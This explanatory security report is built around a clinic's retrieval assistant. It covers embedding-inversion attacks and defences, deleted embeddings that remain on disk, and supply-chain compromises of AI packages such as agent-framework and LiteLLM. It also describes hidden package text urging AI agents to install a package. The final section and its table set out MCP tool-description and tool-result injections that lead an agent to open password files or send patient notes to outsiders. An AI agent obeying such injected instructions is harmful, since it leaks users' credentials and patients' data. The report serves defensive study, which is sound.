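H(x) is the uncertainty about the text before an attacker sees the embedding, and H(x | e′) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If the embedding reduced the uncertainty from 400 bits to 100, the mutual information would be 300 bits. As printed, the paper's training formulas increase the mutual information instead of reducing it. This is probably a sign error, but anyone rebuilding EGuard would need to resolve it.

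EGuard's reported results are much better than those for noise. Against an attacker that used GPT-2 to reconstruct the text in one pass, as in GEIA, EGuard cut token F1 from 82–99% to 3–6% across four embedding models and four datasets. Accuracy at finding the matching question was 97–98% with EGuard, compared with 97–99% for the original embeddings. Two differential privacy methods lowered it to 49–83%.

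Results from another task, summarisation, cast doubt on how much the filter removes. Liu, Yao and colleagues trained a decoder to write summaries from the embeddings, and its ROUGE score fell only from 39.6 to 38.3 when it used filtered T5 embeddings. The inversion attack's F1 on the same dataset was below 4%. If a decoder can summarise a text almost as well from the filtered embedding, that embedding must still contain much of the content, and an attacker could train a similar decoder.

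When Liu, Yao and colleagues applied an EGuard filter to embeddings from a model it hadn't been trained on, both protection and accuracy declined. The clinic would therefore have to train a filter for its own embedding model and test it on its own searches.

Liu, Yao and colleagues consider an adaptive attacker who has the EGuard filter and trains a new inversion network on its output. They report that the filter still gave significant protection. A harder test would add Vec2Text's correction loop, since an attacker with a copy of the filter could apply it to the embedding of each guess.

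## Can embeddings be encrypted, searched and deleted safely?

Strong encryption prevents an attacker who doesn't have the key from inverting embeddings. However, it also makes similarity search impossible, because similar embeddings look unrelated once they are encrypted.

Disk encryption avoids this problem by protecting embeddings only while they are on the disk. The server encrypts data when it writes it and decrypts it when it reads it, so someone who steals the drive gets nothing useful. But while the database is running, the embeddings are in memory as ordinary numbers, because the software needs them to calculate similarities. An intruder on the server, an administrator at the hosting company, or anyone with the database password can still read them.

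A simple option for a small organisation is to encrypt the embeddings with its own key, use the host only for storage, and search on its own computer. A hundred thousand embeddings of 768 numbers take up about 300 MB, which fits in a laptop's memory. The methods below are for larger collections, or for documents that belong to somebody else.

| Method | What the server can still learn | Main cost |
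|---|---|---|
| Secret rotation | How similar any two stored embeddings are, and the embeddings themselves if the key leaks | Almost none |
| SHARD | Part of every embedding, and similarities within groups of documents | 2.4 to 3 seconds per search, plus network time |
| Homomorphic encryption of the question | The stored embeddings, and which of them it scores | From about 0.6 seconds to minutes per search |
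| Protected hardware | Which parts of memory the search uses | Special processors |
| Shadow queries | Embeddings of questions about each document | Ten embeddings per document, and sometimes worse search |
| Pointing the Way | The documents, and roughly what the question is about | 0.1 to 0.6 seconds per search |

### Secret rotation

A rotation turns every embedding by the same angle, which changes the numbers but not the similarities. Suppose that embeddings have two numbers and the clinic's secret key is this matrix, which turns vectors by about 53 degrees:

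$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

| Text | Original | Rotated | Similarity to question, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about chest pain | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | – |
| Keller's note | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.96 |
| Parking notice | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.28 |

The clinic rotates its documents before uploading them and rotates each question before sending it. The host returns Keller's note, just as it would have done without the rotation. This works in any number of dimensions, because for every rotation RᵀR is the identity matrix:

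$$(Ra)\cdot(Rb)=a^{\top}R^{\top}R\,b=a\cdot b$$

The weakness is that one key protects every embedding. Suppose the attacker knows which stored embedding belongs to the parking notice, which is public. They embed the notice themselves, get (0.8, −0.6), and see that the stored version is rotated by 53 degrees. Rotating the stored embedding of Keller's note back by the same angle gives the original, (0.6, 0.8), which the attacker can then try to invert.

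With more dimensions, the attacker needs more known pairs. Kurilenko (2026) tested this in *SHARD* on 192-dimensional embeddings, using a standard method to find the rotation that best fits the known pairs. The last two columns show how often the restored embedding led to the right document in a collection of 10,000.

| Known pairs | Similarity of restored embedding to original | Right document ranked first | Right document in top ten |
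|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 0.38 | 72.2% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 0.62 | 100% | 100% |
| 192 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

Fifty pairs are enough only if the attacker already has a copy of the document and wants to know whether the clinic has it too. Keller's note exists nowhere else, so the attacker would have to restore its embedding accurately and then invert it. That takes closer to 192 pairs here, and more for longer embeddings. Anyone who can add documents to the database can create these pairs. Attacks that need no pairs, such as vec2vec, might also work, but Kurilenko didn't test them against the rotation.

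An attacker with a leaked key can skip all this and simply reverse the rotation. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) rotated 500 embeddings of Wikipedia texts and attacked them with Vec2Text. The recovered text had a ROUGE-L score of 0.073, about the same as when they added heavy noise to the embeddings, so the rotation blocked this attack completely. After they reversed the rotation with the key, the score was 0.215, compared with 0.207 for embeddings that were never rotated. They warn that such keys are often stored in the server's configuration files, where an intruder can find them. The clinic should therefore keep the key on its own machines.

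Multiplying every embedding by a secret number is even weaker. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* points out that an attacker can undo it without any known pairs by scaling each embedding back to length 1.

### SHARD: many keys instead of one

SHARD limits how much each known pair reveals. It first transforms the embeddings so that the directions in which they vary most come first. About the first quarter of each embedding stays readable and supports a rough search. SHARD uses this part to sort the documents into groups, called cells, and rotates the rest of each embedding with a different key for each cell.

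To search, the clinic's computer uses the readable parts to choose perhaps 128 candidates. It then rotates the rest of the question with the key for each cell that contains a candidate, encrypts the results, and sends them to the server. The server scores the candidates without decrypting the question. Because the question and the document are rotated by the same angle, the candidates are ranked in the same order as in an unprotected search.

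Search quality hardly suffers, with nDCG@10 staying within 0.009 of unprotected search across ten combinations of embedding model and document collection. But the encryption is slow. Scoring 128 candidates took a median of 2.4 to 3.0 seconds on a desktop computer, and the server's encrypted answers came to 30 MB. Kurilenko's timings exclude network time. At 100 megabits per second, sending the answers alone would add another 2.4 seconds.

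The extra keys slow down an attacker. With a single key, 32 known pairs let Kurilenko match at least 90% of records by their rotated parts. With 256 cells, the attack needed 8,192 pairs, or 32 per cell. But an attacker who wants one document needs pairs only from its cell, and documents on the same subject tend to share a cell.

The readable part is also a risk. In a test with Vec2Text, hiding the key lowered token F1 from 0.67 to 0.24, but a larger readable part and eight known pairs reversed much of that drop. Changing the keys doesn't prevent records from being matched across releases, because the readable part and the length of the rotated part stay the same. Kurilenko could match more than 99.9% of records across two releases with different keys. He explicitly doesn't claim that SHARD provides cryptographic protection for stored documents.

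### Homomorphic encryption and protected hardware

SHARD's encrypted scoring uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. The clinic encrypts the question's embedding q, the server multiplies it by a stored embedding x, and the clinic decrypts the result:

$$\text{Dec}\big(\text{Enc}(q)\cdot x\big)\approx q\cdot x$$

The approximation is very good. In 315 trials of SHARD's scoring, the largest error was about two millionths and the top result never changed.

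The server can read x in this formula. Kurilenko considers encrypting both sides to require too much computation for searching a million documents, so practical systems usually encrypt the question and leave the stored embeddings readable or merely rotated. This protects the nurse's questions but does little to protect the notes.

The speed of encrypted search depends mainly on how many embeddings the server has to score. In earlier work by Kurilenko, the client used a compressed index to narrow a million documents down to 40, and the whole search took about 0.6 seconds. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that scoring every document homomorphically takes minutes per question for a million chunks.

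Some systems protect the stored documents as well. Hua and colleagues list Compass, which is designed for an organisation that keeps its own documents on an untrusted server. Compass also hides which entries a search accesses. It needs 3.2 to 6.8 times as much server storage, and more work and more rounds of communication for the client.

Embeddings can also be searched inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine, including the host's administrators, can't read. The database decrypts the embeddings there and searches them normally, which avoids slow arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Hua and colleagues note that the host may still learn something from the pattern of memory accesses and from side effects of the processor's design. The environment also can't protect embeddings from compromised database software, because that software runs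 inside it.

### Hiding the question from the owner of the documents

Hua and colleagues address a different situation. Suppose the clinic wants to search a medical publisher's library. The publisher can read its own documents, but the clinic doesn't want to reveal its questions, and the publisher doesn't want to give away more documents than the clinic has paid for. Their protocol works as follows:

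1. The clinic turns the question into a rough code of 256 bits, adds noise, and sends it. The publisher finds the few hundred or few thousand documents with the closest codes.
2. The clinic sends the question's exact embedding under homomorphic encryption. The publisher scores the candidates without being able to read the question or the scores.
3. The clinic decrypts the scores and picks perhaps ten documents. A technique called oblivious transfer lets it unlock those ten, while the publisher doesn't learn which ones it chose.

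For the question "Who made the poppies at Tower of London?", the rough code first returned passages about Downing Street, paper poppies and the Eiffel Tower. It ranked the passage with the answer 1,439th, but the encrypted scoring raised it to fifth.

With 2.7 million passages, the protocol added 0.12 seconds for 500 candidates and 0.57 seconds for 3,000. Generating an answer took 5.7 seconds, so a user would barely notice the delay. Hua and colleagues used powerful servers and a fast connection, but searching a smaller collection at 100 megabits per second still took only 0.3 to 1.2 seconds. With 2,000 candidates, search kept 99.4% of its normal nDCG@10, a measure of how well the top ten results are ranked. Some rival systems were far slower. Pisces, for example, took 944 seconds for a search.

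The 99.4% figure requires ε = 64, where differential privacy guarantees almost nothing, so the evidence for the protocol's privacy comes from attack tests. In one example, the attack recovered an organisation's name and purpose from an ordinary embedding, but produced only an unrelated passage about geography from the noisy code. The code still reveals the general topic by design. The publisher might learn that somebody at the clinic is asking about chest pain, but probably not that the question is about a particular drug's side effect.

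### Storing questions instead of documents

In the shadow-query method, a language model writes ten questions or search phrases that each of the clinic's documents could answer, ten per document, and the database stores their embeddings instead of the document's own. A separate list records which document each embedding belongs to. The clinic has to keep this list secret, or an attacker could use it to immediately group each document's ten embeddings together.

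Search quality changed only slightly on most of ten test collections. The change in nDCG@10 ranged from a gain of 0.038 to a loss of 0.075. Without a defence, Vec2Text's reconstructions scored an average of 0.91 for single-word overlap with the original documents. The average fell to 0.27 when Vec2Text attacked one shadow query per document. An adaptive attacker looked for embeddings close to the first one, inverted all of them, and asked the same language model to piece the document together. This raised the overall average to 0.34, and the score on the worst collection was 0.45.

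These scores probably make the method look safer than it is. The language model writes the shadow queries to cover the document's main points, and together they contained 48% to 80% of its words. They are also short, which makes them easy to invert. An attacker who recovered the query "Maria Keller chest pain since Monday" would learn the patient's name and symptom, even though the query contains few of the words in a two-page note. The attack tests used documents cut to 32 tokens and didn't count how many names or other facts were recovered.

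### Deleted embeddings that stay on disk

Deleting an embedding is harder than it looks because many vector databases search using a graph called HNSW, in which each embedding links to its nearest neighbours and a search moves from link to link. Removing an embedding would break some of these links, so the software often only marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results.

In June 2026, Chakraborttii and colleagues checked what remains. They stored 5,000 embeddings of Wikipedia texts in each of three systems and deleted 500:

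- **ChromaDB** no longer returned the deleted entries. But when the team read the index file directly, all 500 embeddings were still there, virtually unchanged.
- **FAISS**, a widely used search library, has no delete function for this type of index. An application can only hide an entry, and the team recovered every embedding.
- **Weaviate** stores data in a format that the team couldn't read. Its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 MB after the deletions, which suggests that the embeddings were still there but doesn't prove it.

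To do this, an attacker needs access to the files, for example through a backup, a misconfigured storage account or a job at the hosting company. The team then ran the published Vec2Text networks on the deleted embeddings.

| Deleted texts | Result |
|---|---|
| 500 Wikipedia texts | ROUGE-L of 0.207 |
| 98 biographies of living people | 25.5% of person names and 46.4% of places |
| 1,000 invented patient records | 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but no birth dates or record numbers |
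| 100 real intensive-care notes | ROUGE-L of 0.005 to 0.009 |

Because some of the names might have been lucky guesses or come up because other documents mentioned the same people, the team picked 50 deleted texts whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data. Vec2Text still identified something from nine of them.

The results on the invented patient records overstate the danger for a clinic, because software generated those records in a regular format. Chakraborttii and colleagues describe the result as close to an upper bound. The attack failed almost completely on the real notes, which are full of doctors' shorthand.

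Further training on about 43,000 samples, mostly medical transcripts, and a wider search raised the score for the real notes to 0.232. This is weak evidence, because the training data included notes from the same small collection and the score covers only the records the team retained. The score also doesn't measure the recovery of names, because these notes contain none. Real notes are not safe in general, since 89% of full names were recovered from 32-token notes, but long notes are much harder to recover than the results for the invented records suggest.

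The paper also states that the attacker doesn't need to know the embedding model. Its only evidence is that the finished reconstructions scored as similar to the originals when compared using other models. When the team tried the same attack on OpenAI embeddings, ROUGE-L was 0.02.

### Destroying the key

As a remedy, Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the deleted embeddings and destroying the key. Each user has a separate key, so the clinic could erase one patient's data without affecting anyone else's. Encrypting 500 embeddings took 2.5 milliseconds, and Vec2Text then recovered nothing. Without the key, the encrypted embeddings look like random numbers, so no future inversion network could recover the text either.

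This only works if no copy of the key survives. The team found that deleting a key from SQLite, a common small database, leaves it in unused parts of the database file. They recommend keeping keys in separate security hardware or overwriting them before deletion. An intruder with full control of the server could also copy a key from memory before the clinic destroys it.

Earlier copies are a bigger problem. In this scheme, the embeddings stay readable until the clinic deletes them, so last month's backup still contains them. Chakraborttii and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they reject the simpler remedy of rebuilding the index without the deleted entries because it also leaves earlier copies intact. To protect backups, the clinic would have to encrypt each patient's embeddings before backing them up and keep the keys out of the backup. Destroying a patient's key would then make every copy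 of that patient's embeddings useless.

Rebuilding the index also has an advantage, because it removes the encrypted embeddings that otherwise stay in the search graph as meaningless points. With those points left in, the share of correct results in the top ten fell to 90.4% in the team's test. A clinic could destroy the key straight away and rebuild the index later.

The scheme also produces a digitally signed record of each deletion. An auditor can use the record to check who signed it and when, but not to confirm that no other copy of the key or the embeddings exists.

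### What the law requires

Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right has exceptions, including for records that the law requires an organisation to keep, which often include medical notes. Article 5 forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary and requires organisations to be able to show that they comply.

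Merely marking an embedding as deleted is hard to reconcile with these rules, though the GDPR doesn't say how to erase data from a database. Chakraborttii and colleagues cite guidelines 05/2019 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a rule that erasure must be verifiable and irreversible and must extend to backups. Those guidelines are about removing results from search engines, so they only weakly support such a rule. For health data in the United States, the paper cites guidance from the standards agency NIST, which recognises destroying the encryption key as a way to erase data.

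A report by the EDPB (2026), based on answers from 764 organisations, found that some responded to erasure requests with ineffective anonymisation instead of deleting the data. Backups were another recurring difficulty, according to Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined* (2026). A clinic that deletes Keller's note but keeps its embedding as "anonymous" data could be making the same mistake as the organisations that relied on ineffective anonymisation.

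Under the GDPR, an embedding is personal data if it relates to someone who can be identified by means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. For the clinic, the embedding of Keller's note is almost certainly personal data, because the clinic can identify Keller from the attached document number. The answer is less clear for a host that has only the embeddings. It may depend on how well inversion works on that kind of text, and embeddings of short texts that contain names are the hardest to call anonymous.

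Germany's data-protection authorities discuss vector databases in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). They assume that the database may contain personal data and advise organisations to remove or anonymise any they don't need. In the guidance's standard example, the organisation runs the whole system itself and stores the text beside the embeddings, so the example doesn't show how the guidance would apply to a host that has only embeddings. The guidance also describes the database's contents as easy to update, delete and disclose. This is easier than doing the same with facts that a language model has absorbed in training, but the ChromaDB result shows that an organisation still has to check what its delete command does.

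### Simple access rules

Few applications need the embeddings themselves. The clinic's assistant needs only the text of the matching chunks, or their document numbers, so the database shouldn't return raw embeddings to it. Only the software that builds and maintains the index needs permission to export them.

Exact similarity scores can also reveal an embedding. In the two-dimensional example, suppose an attacker can submit questions whose embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the scores for Keller's note are 0.6 and 0.8, its embedding must be (0.6, 0.8). With 768 dimensions, the attacker needs scores for 768 sufficiently different questions. Hua and colleagues therefore limit how many times each account can score a document, but they warn that someone with many accounts can evade the limit. If users don't need the scores, the database can return the results in order without them.

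Customers who share a host should have separate databases with separate passwords. If they have to share one database, the server should restrict each search according to who has logged in. It shouldn't rely on a filter that the language model writes, because a hidden instruction in a document could cause the model to change it. Searches within an organisation should be restricted in the same way, since a receptionist, for example, may have no right to see psychiatric notes. BVDW's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025), a paper from a German digital-industry association, recommends access rules based on attributes, which could include a person's role or department.

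## How do compromised packages get into agent systems?

Access rules don't help against a malicious package, because it runs with the assistant's own permissions. To get one into the assistant, an attacker can take over a package the clinic's developers already use, or publish a new package and wait for a person or a coding model to choose it.

### From a publisher's account to the clinic's server

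Suppose the clinic built its assistant with Microsoft Agent Framework, a free toolkit for building agents. The developers' list of requirements includes the package agent-framework, version 1.26 or later. A new version reaches the clinic in four steps:

1. Somebody with publishing rights uploads it to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. PyPI checks the uploader's credentials, but nobody has to approve the code.
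2. The next time the clinic's build server assembles the assistant, an installer called pip downloads the newest version that meets the requirement.
3. pip reads that version's own list of requirements, downloads those packages too, and does the same for their requirements. These are the clinic's indirect dependencies.
4. Some of the downloaded code runs, either on the build server or on the machine that hosts the assistant.

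Compromised packages can get into agent systems through indirect dependencies, which are easy to overlook. After attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to language models, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that people might have received the malicious versions through an agent framework or MCP server that depended on it. The same can happen with ordinary web software. When attackers compromised axios, a widely used npm package, Microsoft (2026) warned that build machines might have fetched the malicious versions automatically.

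Build servers make even brief attacks worthwhile. If a server runs n builds a day at regular intervals, and a malicious version stays available for w minutes, the chance that at least one build downloads it is

$$P=\min\left(1,\frac{n\,w}{1440}\right)$$

because a day has 1,440 minutes. For a version available for 45 minutes, the chance is about 3% with one build a day and 75% with one an hour. This assumes that every build looks for new versions. Pinning, which fixes a component to one exact version, prevents that, provided the developers also pin the indirect dependencies. A lockfile does this by listing the exact version of every package, ideally with a cryptographic hash.

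Malicious packages start their code in different ways. npm packages can include scripts that run during installation. Most Python packages arrive as wheels, ready-made archives that pip only unpacks, so their code doesn't run until something else starts it. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package that ran when a program imported it, whereas the agent-framework malware didn't depend on an import. LiteLLM (2026) explained that its users were safe from the Mistral package because LiteLLM never imports it.

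### The agent-framework compromise

On November 17, 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of agent-framework to PyPI. Microsoft confirmed that the uploads were unauthorised and that both versions contained credential-stealing code (Taylor, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*). Most of the times given below come from SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026).

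| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 12, 18:25 | Microsoft publishes 1.26.0, the last clean version |
| November 17, 20:35 | The attacker publishes 1.26.1 |
| 20:57 | SafeDep's scanner flags 1.26.1 |
| 21:08 | With 1.26.1 gone from PyPI, the attacker publishes 1.26.2 |
| 21:12 | SafeDep's scanner flags 1.26.2 |
| About 21:20 | Neither version is available any longer |

SafeDep, a security company, found the malware by automatically scanning the contents of the uploaded files. It detected the first version in 22 minutes and the second in four. Removing 1.26.1 did little by itself because the attacker could still publish. The end time of 21:20 comes from *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, by Aikido, another security company.

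The malicious versions were published only as wheels, whereas every version from 1.20.0 to 1.26.0 also included a source archive. The wheel also grew from 6,681 bytes to 10,402. Read (2026) noted in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis for Wiz, that Microsoft's GitHub repository contained no release numbered 1.26.1. Legitimate releases also appear together with a matching version of agent-framework-core, which holds the framework's main code, but 1.26.1 still used core version 1.26.0. This kept applications working normally, so their users had no reason to suspect anything.

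A developer could have spotted these differences by comparing the releases, but pip doesn't check for them. Checking for a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a file, would not have helped. SafeDep points out that the legitimate version, 1.26.0, had none either.

The malware could run without any program importing the package. Each time Python starts, it reads any .pth files in its folder of installed packages. These files mainly tell Python where to find code, but they can also contain a line that runs code, and both malicious versions added a file that did. Running an unrelated test on the same machine was enough to start the malware, which moved to a separate background process so that it didn't delay the test. Even removing the package with pip could trigger it, because pip is itself a Python program. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft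 agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* relays a warning about this from the security company JFrog.

**What it looked for.** The malware was written mainly for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for build servers. According to Read, it collected:

- environment variables, the settings through which programs often receive passwords, if their names contained words such as TOKEN, SECRET or OPENAI
- similar values from up to 300 other running processes
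- up to 60 files containing credentials for services such as Azure, Git, Docker and Hugging Face
- new access tokens that it requested from Azure for a dozen services, including storage and search

Version 1.26.2 raised the limit to 80 files and also requested identity tokens from GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software. If an organisation's Azure account is set up to accept identity tokens from a GitHub build, an attacker can exchange that build's token for access to Azure without stealing a password.

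Search and storage tokens are a particular risk for a RAG system. Azure's search service can hold a vector index, so a thief with a suitable token might be able to copy the clinic's embeddings and any text stored beside them. But the requests may not have succeeded. According to KBY Technologies, JFrog found that the one to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, was malformed and would have failed.

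The number of victims was far smaller than the package's usual downloads, which news reports put at almost 200,000 a month. Read's figure of 41,000 downloads a week works out at about four a minute, or roughly 180 in 45 minutes, and some of those installations would have been pinned to older versions. The malware sent stolen data to a free account on webhook.site, a service for inspecting test messages, and Read confirmed that the account captured at most 50 messages. One machine could have sent several, and some may have come from researchers. Still, a single message from a build server could contain working keys to an organisation's whole cloud account.

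Taylor warns that removing compromised packages from PyPI doesn't delete copies in caches, internal mirrors or container images (packaged systems that organisations store and start later). A container image the clinic built that evening could therefore still run the malware weeks later.

Microsoft hasn't explained how the attacker got in. SafeDep found that PyPI listed a second maintainer for agent-framework whose account was created on the day of the attack. That account is a likely source of the uploads, but PyPI doesn't publish who uploaded a file. The account could also publish to five related packages, and pip installs four of them along with agent-framework.

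This complicated Microsoft's advice to pin agent-framework to version 1.26.0, because that version accepts newer releases of the four packages. The account still had access on November 18, and as long as it did, someone using it could have reached people who followed the advice by publishing a new release. SafeDep found no new releases of those packages at the time, and Taylor wrote a week later that the framework's other Python packages were not affected. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported on December 1 that Microsoft had taken the project's GitHub repository offline as a precaution and had given no date for reopening it.

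It was the second such attack on a Microsoft Python package in six months. In May, an attacker with a stolen token published three malicious versions of durabletask within 35 minutes. StepSecurity reported that the package had more than 400,000 downloads a month. SafeDep found no evidence linking the two attacks.

### Hijacked maintainers: LiteLLM

LiteLLM gives an application access to many companies' language models through one interface, so a machine that runs it may hold a key for each company. Attackers have compromised it twice in 2026.

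The March attack began with Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's developers used to scan their software for security flaws. A compromised version of Trivy exposed the token LiteLLM used for publishing, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On March 24, the attackers used the token to publish LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stole cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. Three days later they did the same to telnyx, a package for phone services. Datadog Security Labs traced the campaign's path through Trivy, npm and two security companies to PyPI.

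PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes, or 152 minutes. Normally, people and build servers install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. The share that received a malicious version was therefore about

$$\frac{119{,}000}{152\times 1{,}700}\approx 46\%$$

PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the latest version. This is the best available measurement of how many users such an attack can reach. However, it counts every download as an installation, and a build server may download the same package many times a day. If the same share applied to agent-framework, its malicious versions would have reached about 70 to 90 installations.

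LiteLLM reported that the versions were available for only about 40 minutes. That would imply almost 3,000 downloads a minute, far more than the package normally gets, so PyPI's figure is more plausible.

The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a much larger estimate of more than 2,500 affected organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. The pipeline figure is over three times PyPI's download count. It may include pipelines that used stored copies, or that depended on LiteLLM but never received the malicious versions. Neither figure measures how many organisations lost credentials that an attacker later used. As a precaution, Trend Micro told anyone who had updated since March 24 to assume that their keys had been stolen.

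The malware attracted attention because of a bug that, according to Trend Micro, made it start copies of itself endlessly until the machine crashed. Even so, PyPI didn't receive its first report until 79 minutes after the upload, and removal took another 72 minutes. Malware without the bug might have stayed available much longer.

LiteLLM's developers then rebuilt their release system and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces permanent publishing tokens with short-lived ones. On October 21, an attacker compromised the release system, which then built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. This version stole credentials and loaded tools for controlling the victim's machine remotely.

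The October attack would have been harder for users to detect. In March, the attackers had uploaded their files directly to PyPI, so users could have detected them by comparing the release with LiteLLM's normal release process. In October, the malicious version came from that process and had a genuine signature. The malicious version also went to the registries where LiteLLM publishes container images. Users of the official image had escaped the March attack because its developers had pinned the packages inside it.

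### Malware that spreads by itself

A build server or developer's laptop often holds credentials for publishing other packages. According to PyPI, malware steals publishing tokens from the machines that install it, and attackers use those tokens to compromise more packages, which reach more machines.

A worm can spread from one package to another automatically. In September 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that a worm called Shai-Hulud had compromised more than 500 npm packages. It searched infected machines for credentials, used them to log in to npm as the developer, and published infected versions of that developer's other packages.

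The average number of packages that each infected package goes on to infect is roughly

$$R=m\times s\times k$$

where m is the number of machines that run the infected version before its removal, s is the share of those machines with a usable publishing token, and k is the number of new packages that each token can reach. To take invented numbers, 200 machines, a share of 2% and three packages per token give R = 12. The worm keeps spreading as long as R stays above 1. Faster removal lowers m, and tokens that expire quickly lower s. In practice, R also falls as the worm runs out of uninfected packages.

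In May 2026, a related campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM. One of the PyPI packages was the Mistral package whose malicious code ran on import. In July, Microsoft (2026) identified another coordinated compromise, which affected the npm packages of AsyncAPI, a project whose tools generate code for developers. These figures count packages regardless of how many users each has, so they don't measure the number of victims.

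Governments as well as criminals may be behind attacks on the software supply chain. In August 2026, Amazon attributed a series of these attacks to North Korea. A state-backed group can wait before using what it has stolen, so a victim that hasn't replaced its keys may still be at risk even if nothing happens in the first few weeks after the theft.

### Lookalike and invented names

Attackers can publish malware as a new package without stealing a publisher's account. PyPI reports that most of the malware on its registry arrives this way, often under names resembling those of popular packages. With 700 to 800 new projects a day, its staff depend on outside researchers to find the malicious ones.

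In June 2026, someone published a package called syncagents that impersonated the legitimate package agentsync. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-6083* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, the attacker copied the original's Python code word for word, and the links on the package's page led to the real project. A developer who checked the documentation would have found nothing wrong. The entry doesn't give a number of victims.

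Coding models create another opening when they recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to follow the recommendation. Spracklen and colleagues, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

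An attacker needs to predict which package names a model will invent, and many are predictable. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated a sample of the prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of those names reappeared in all ten repetitions. An attacker could therefore collect likely names by asking a model ordinary programming questions.

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024), Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security describes registering an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models had repeatedly invented, to test whether people would install it. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The package was harmless, so the download count measures exposure, not damage.

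Both studies used models that are now old, and current ones probably invent fewer package names. A model that can search the registry can also detect that a package is missing, but this check fails once an attacker has registered the name.

### What agents change

A developer who installs an unfamiliar package may notice a misspelt name or that the project is only two days old. An agent can choose, install and run a package as part of a longer task, while the person who assigned the task sees only the result. If the clinic's assistant is allowed to install packages when it writes programs, a nurse's request to tabulate blood results could bring in code that no developer has checked.

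Attackers have started to write package descriptions aimed at AI agents. OSV's *MAL-2026-3369* (2026) reports that the description of a PyPI package called dabrius contained a hidden message urging AI agents to install it over other packages. Once installed, the package collected potentially sensitive data, and by version 1.0.7 it was sending basic information to an outside server. The entry does not show that any agent followed the hidden message.

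Opening somebody else's code can be risky too. In June 2026, Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware in its code. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* cites researchers who found that the malware would steal credentials from people who opened the code in AI coding tools such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. StepSecurity counted 73 repositories, 39 of which went offline within 38 seconds. It took this as a sign of an automated response, so the count probably reflects Microsoft's caution more than the number of repositories that contained malware.

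Agents also tend to run on machines that hold many keys, since they need access to models, databases, calendars and messaging services. The agent-framework malware searched for credentials with names linked to OpenAI, Hugging Face and Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform. An attacker who steals the clinic assistant's keys could reach its vector database without going through the assistant again.

There is much less evidence that agents make successful attacks more common. None of these reports compares how often agents install malicious packages with how often people do. The largest measured effect, the 119,000 LiteLLM downloads, depended on installers fetching the newest version automatically, which build servers did long before anyone used agents.

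Agents can also help with the response to an attack. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) links to the transcripts of Callum McMahon, who reported the March malware to PyPI. McMahon used Claude to inspect a fresh download in an isolated container. Claude confirmed that the download contained the malicious file and suggested whom to contact at PyPI.

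## How can tool descriptions and skills turn an agent against its user?

A tool description or a skill can do harm through text alone, unlike a malicious package, which does harm by running code. This works because the agent follows the instructions in the text using its own legitimate tools and permissions.

### An MCP session, step by step

Suppose the clinic's assistant uses one MCP server for messages and another for the appointment calendar, and a nurse asks it to tell a colleague that Maria Keller's appointment has moved. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, describe how such a session runs:

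1. When the assistant starts, the software around the language model connects to both servers. Each server sends the names of its tools and a description of each one in ordinary language.
2. The software copies these descriptions into the model's prompt.
3. The nurse's request arrives. The model chooses a tool, fills in the recipient and the text, and the software sends this call to the messaging server.
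4. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which also enters the prompt. The model then answers the nurse or calls another tool.

The model reads both servers' descriptions in the same prompt, and nothing stops one server's description from mentioning the other server's tools. If the calendar server is malicious, its operator can act at several points:

| Where the operator acts | What the operator does | Possible effect at the clinic |
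|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Hides an instruction in the text that the model reads at the start | The assistant opens a file of passwords before it checks the calendar |
| Another server's tool | Writes a description that sets a rule for the messaging tool | The message about Keller goes to an outside address |
| Tool result | Adds an instruction to the calendar's reply | The assistant searches the patient notes and copies them into an appointment |
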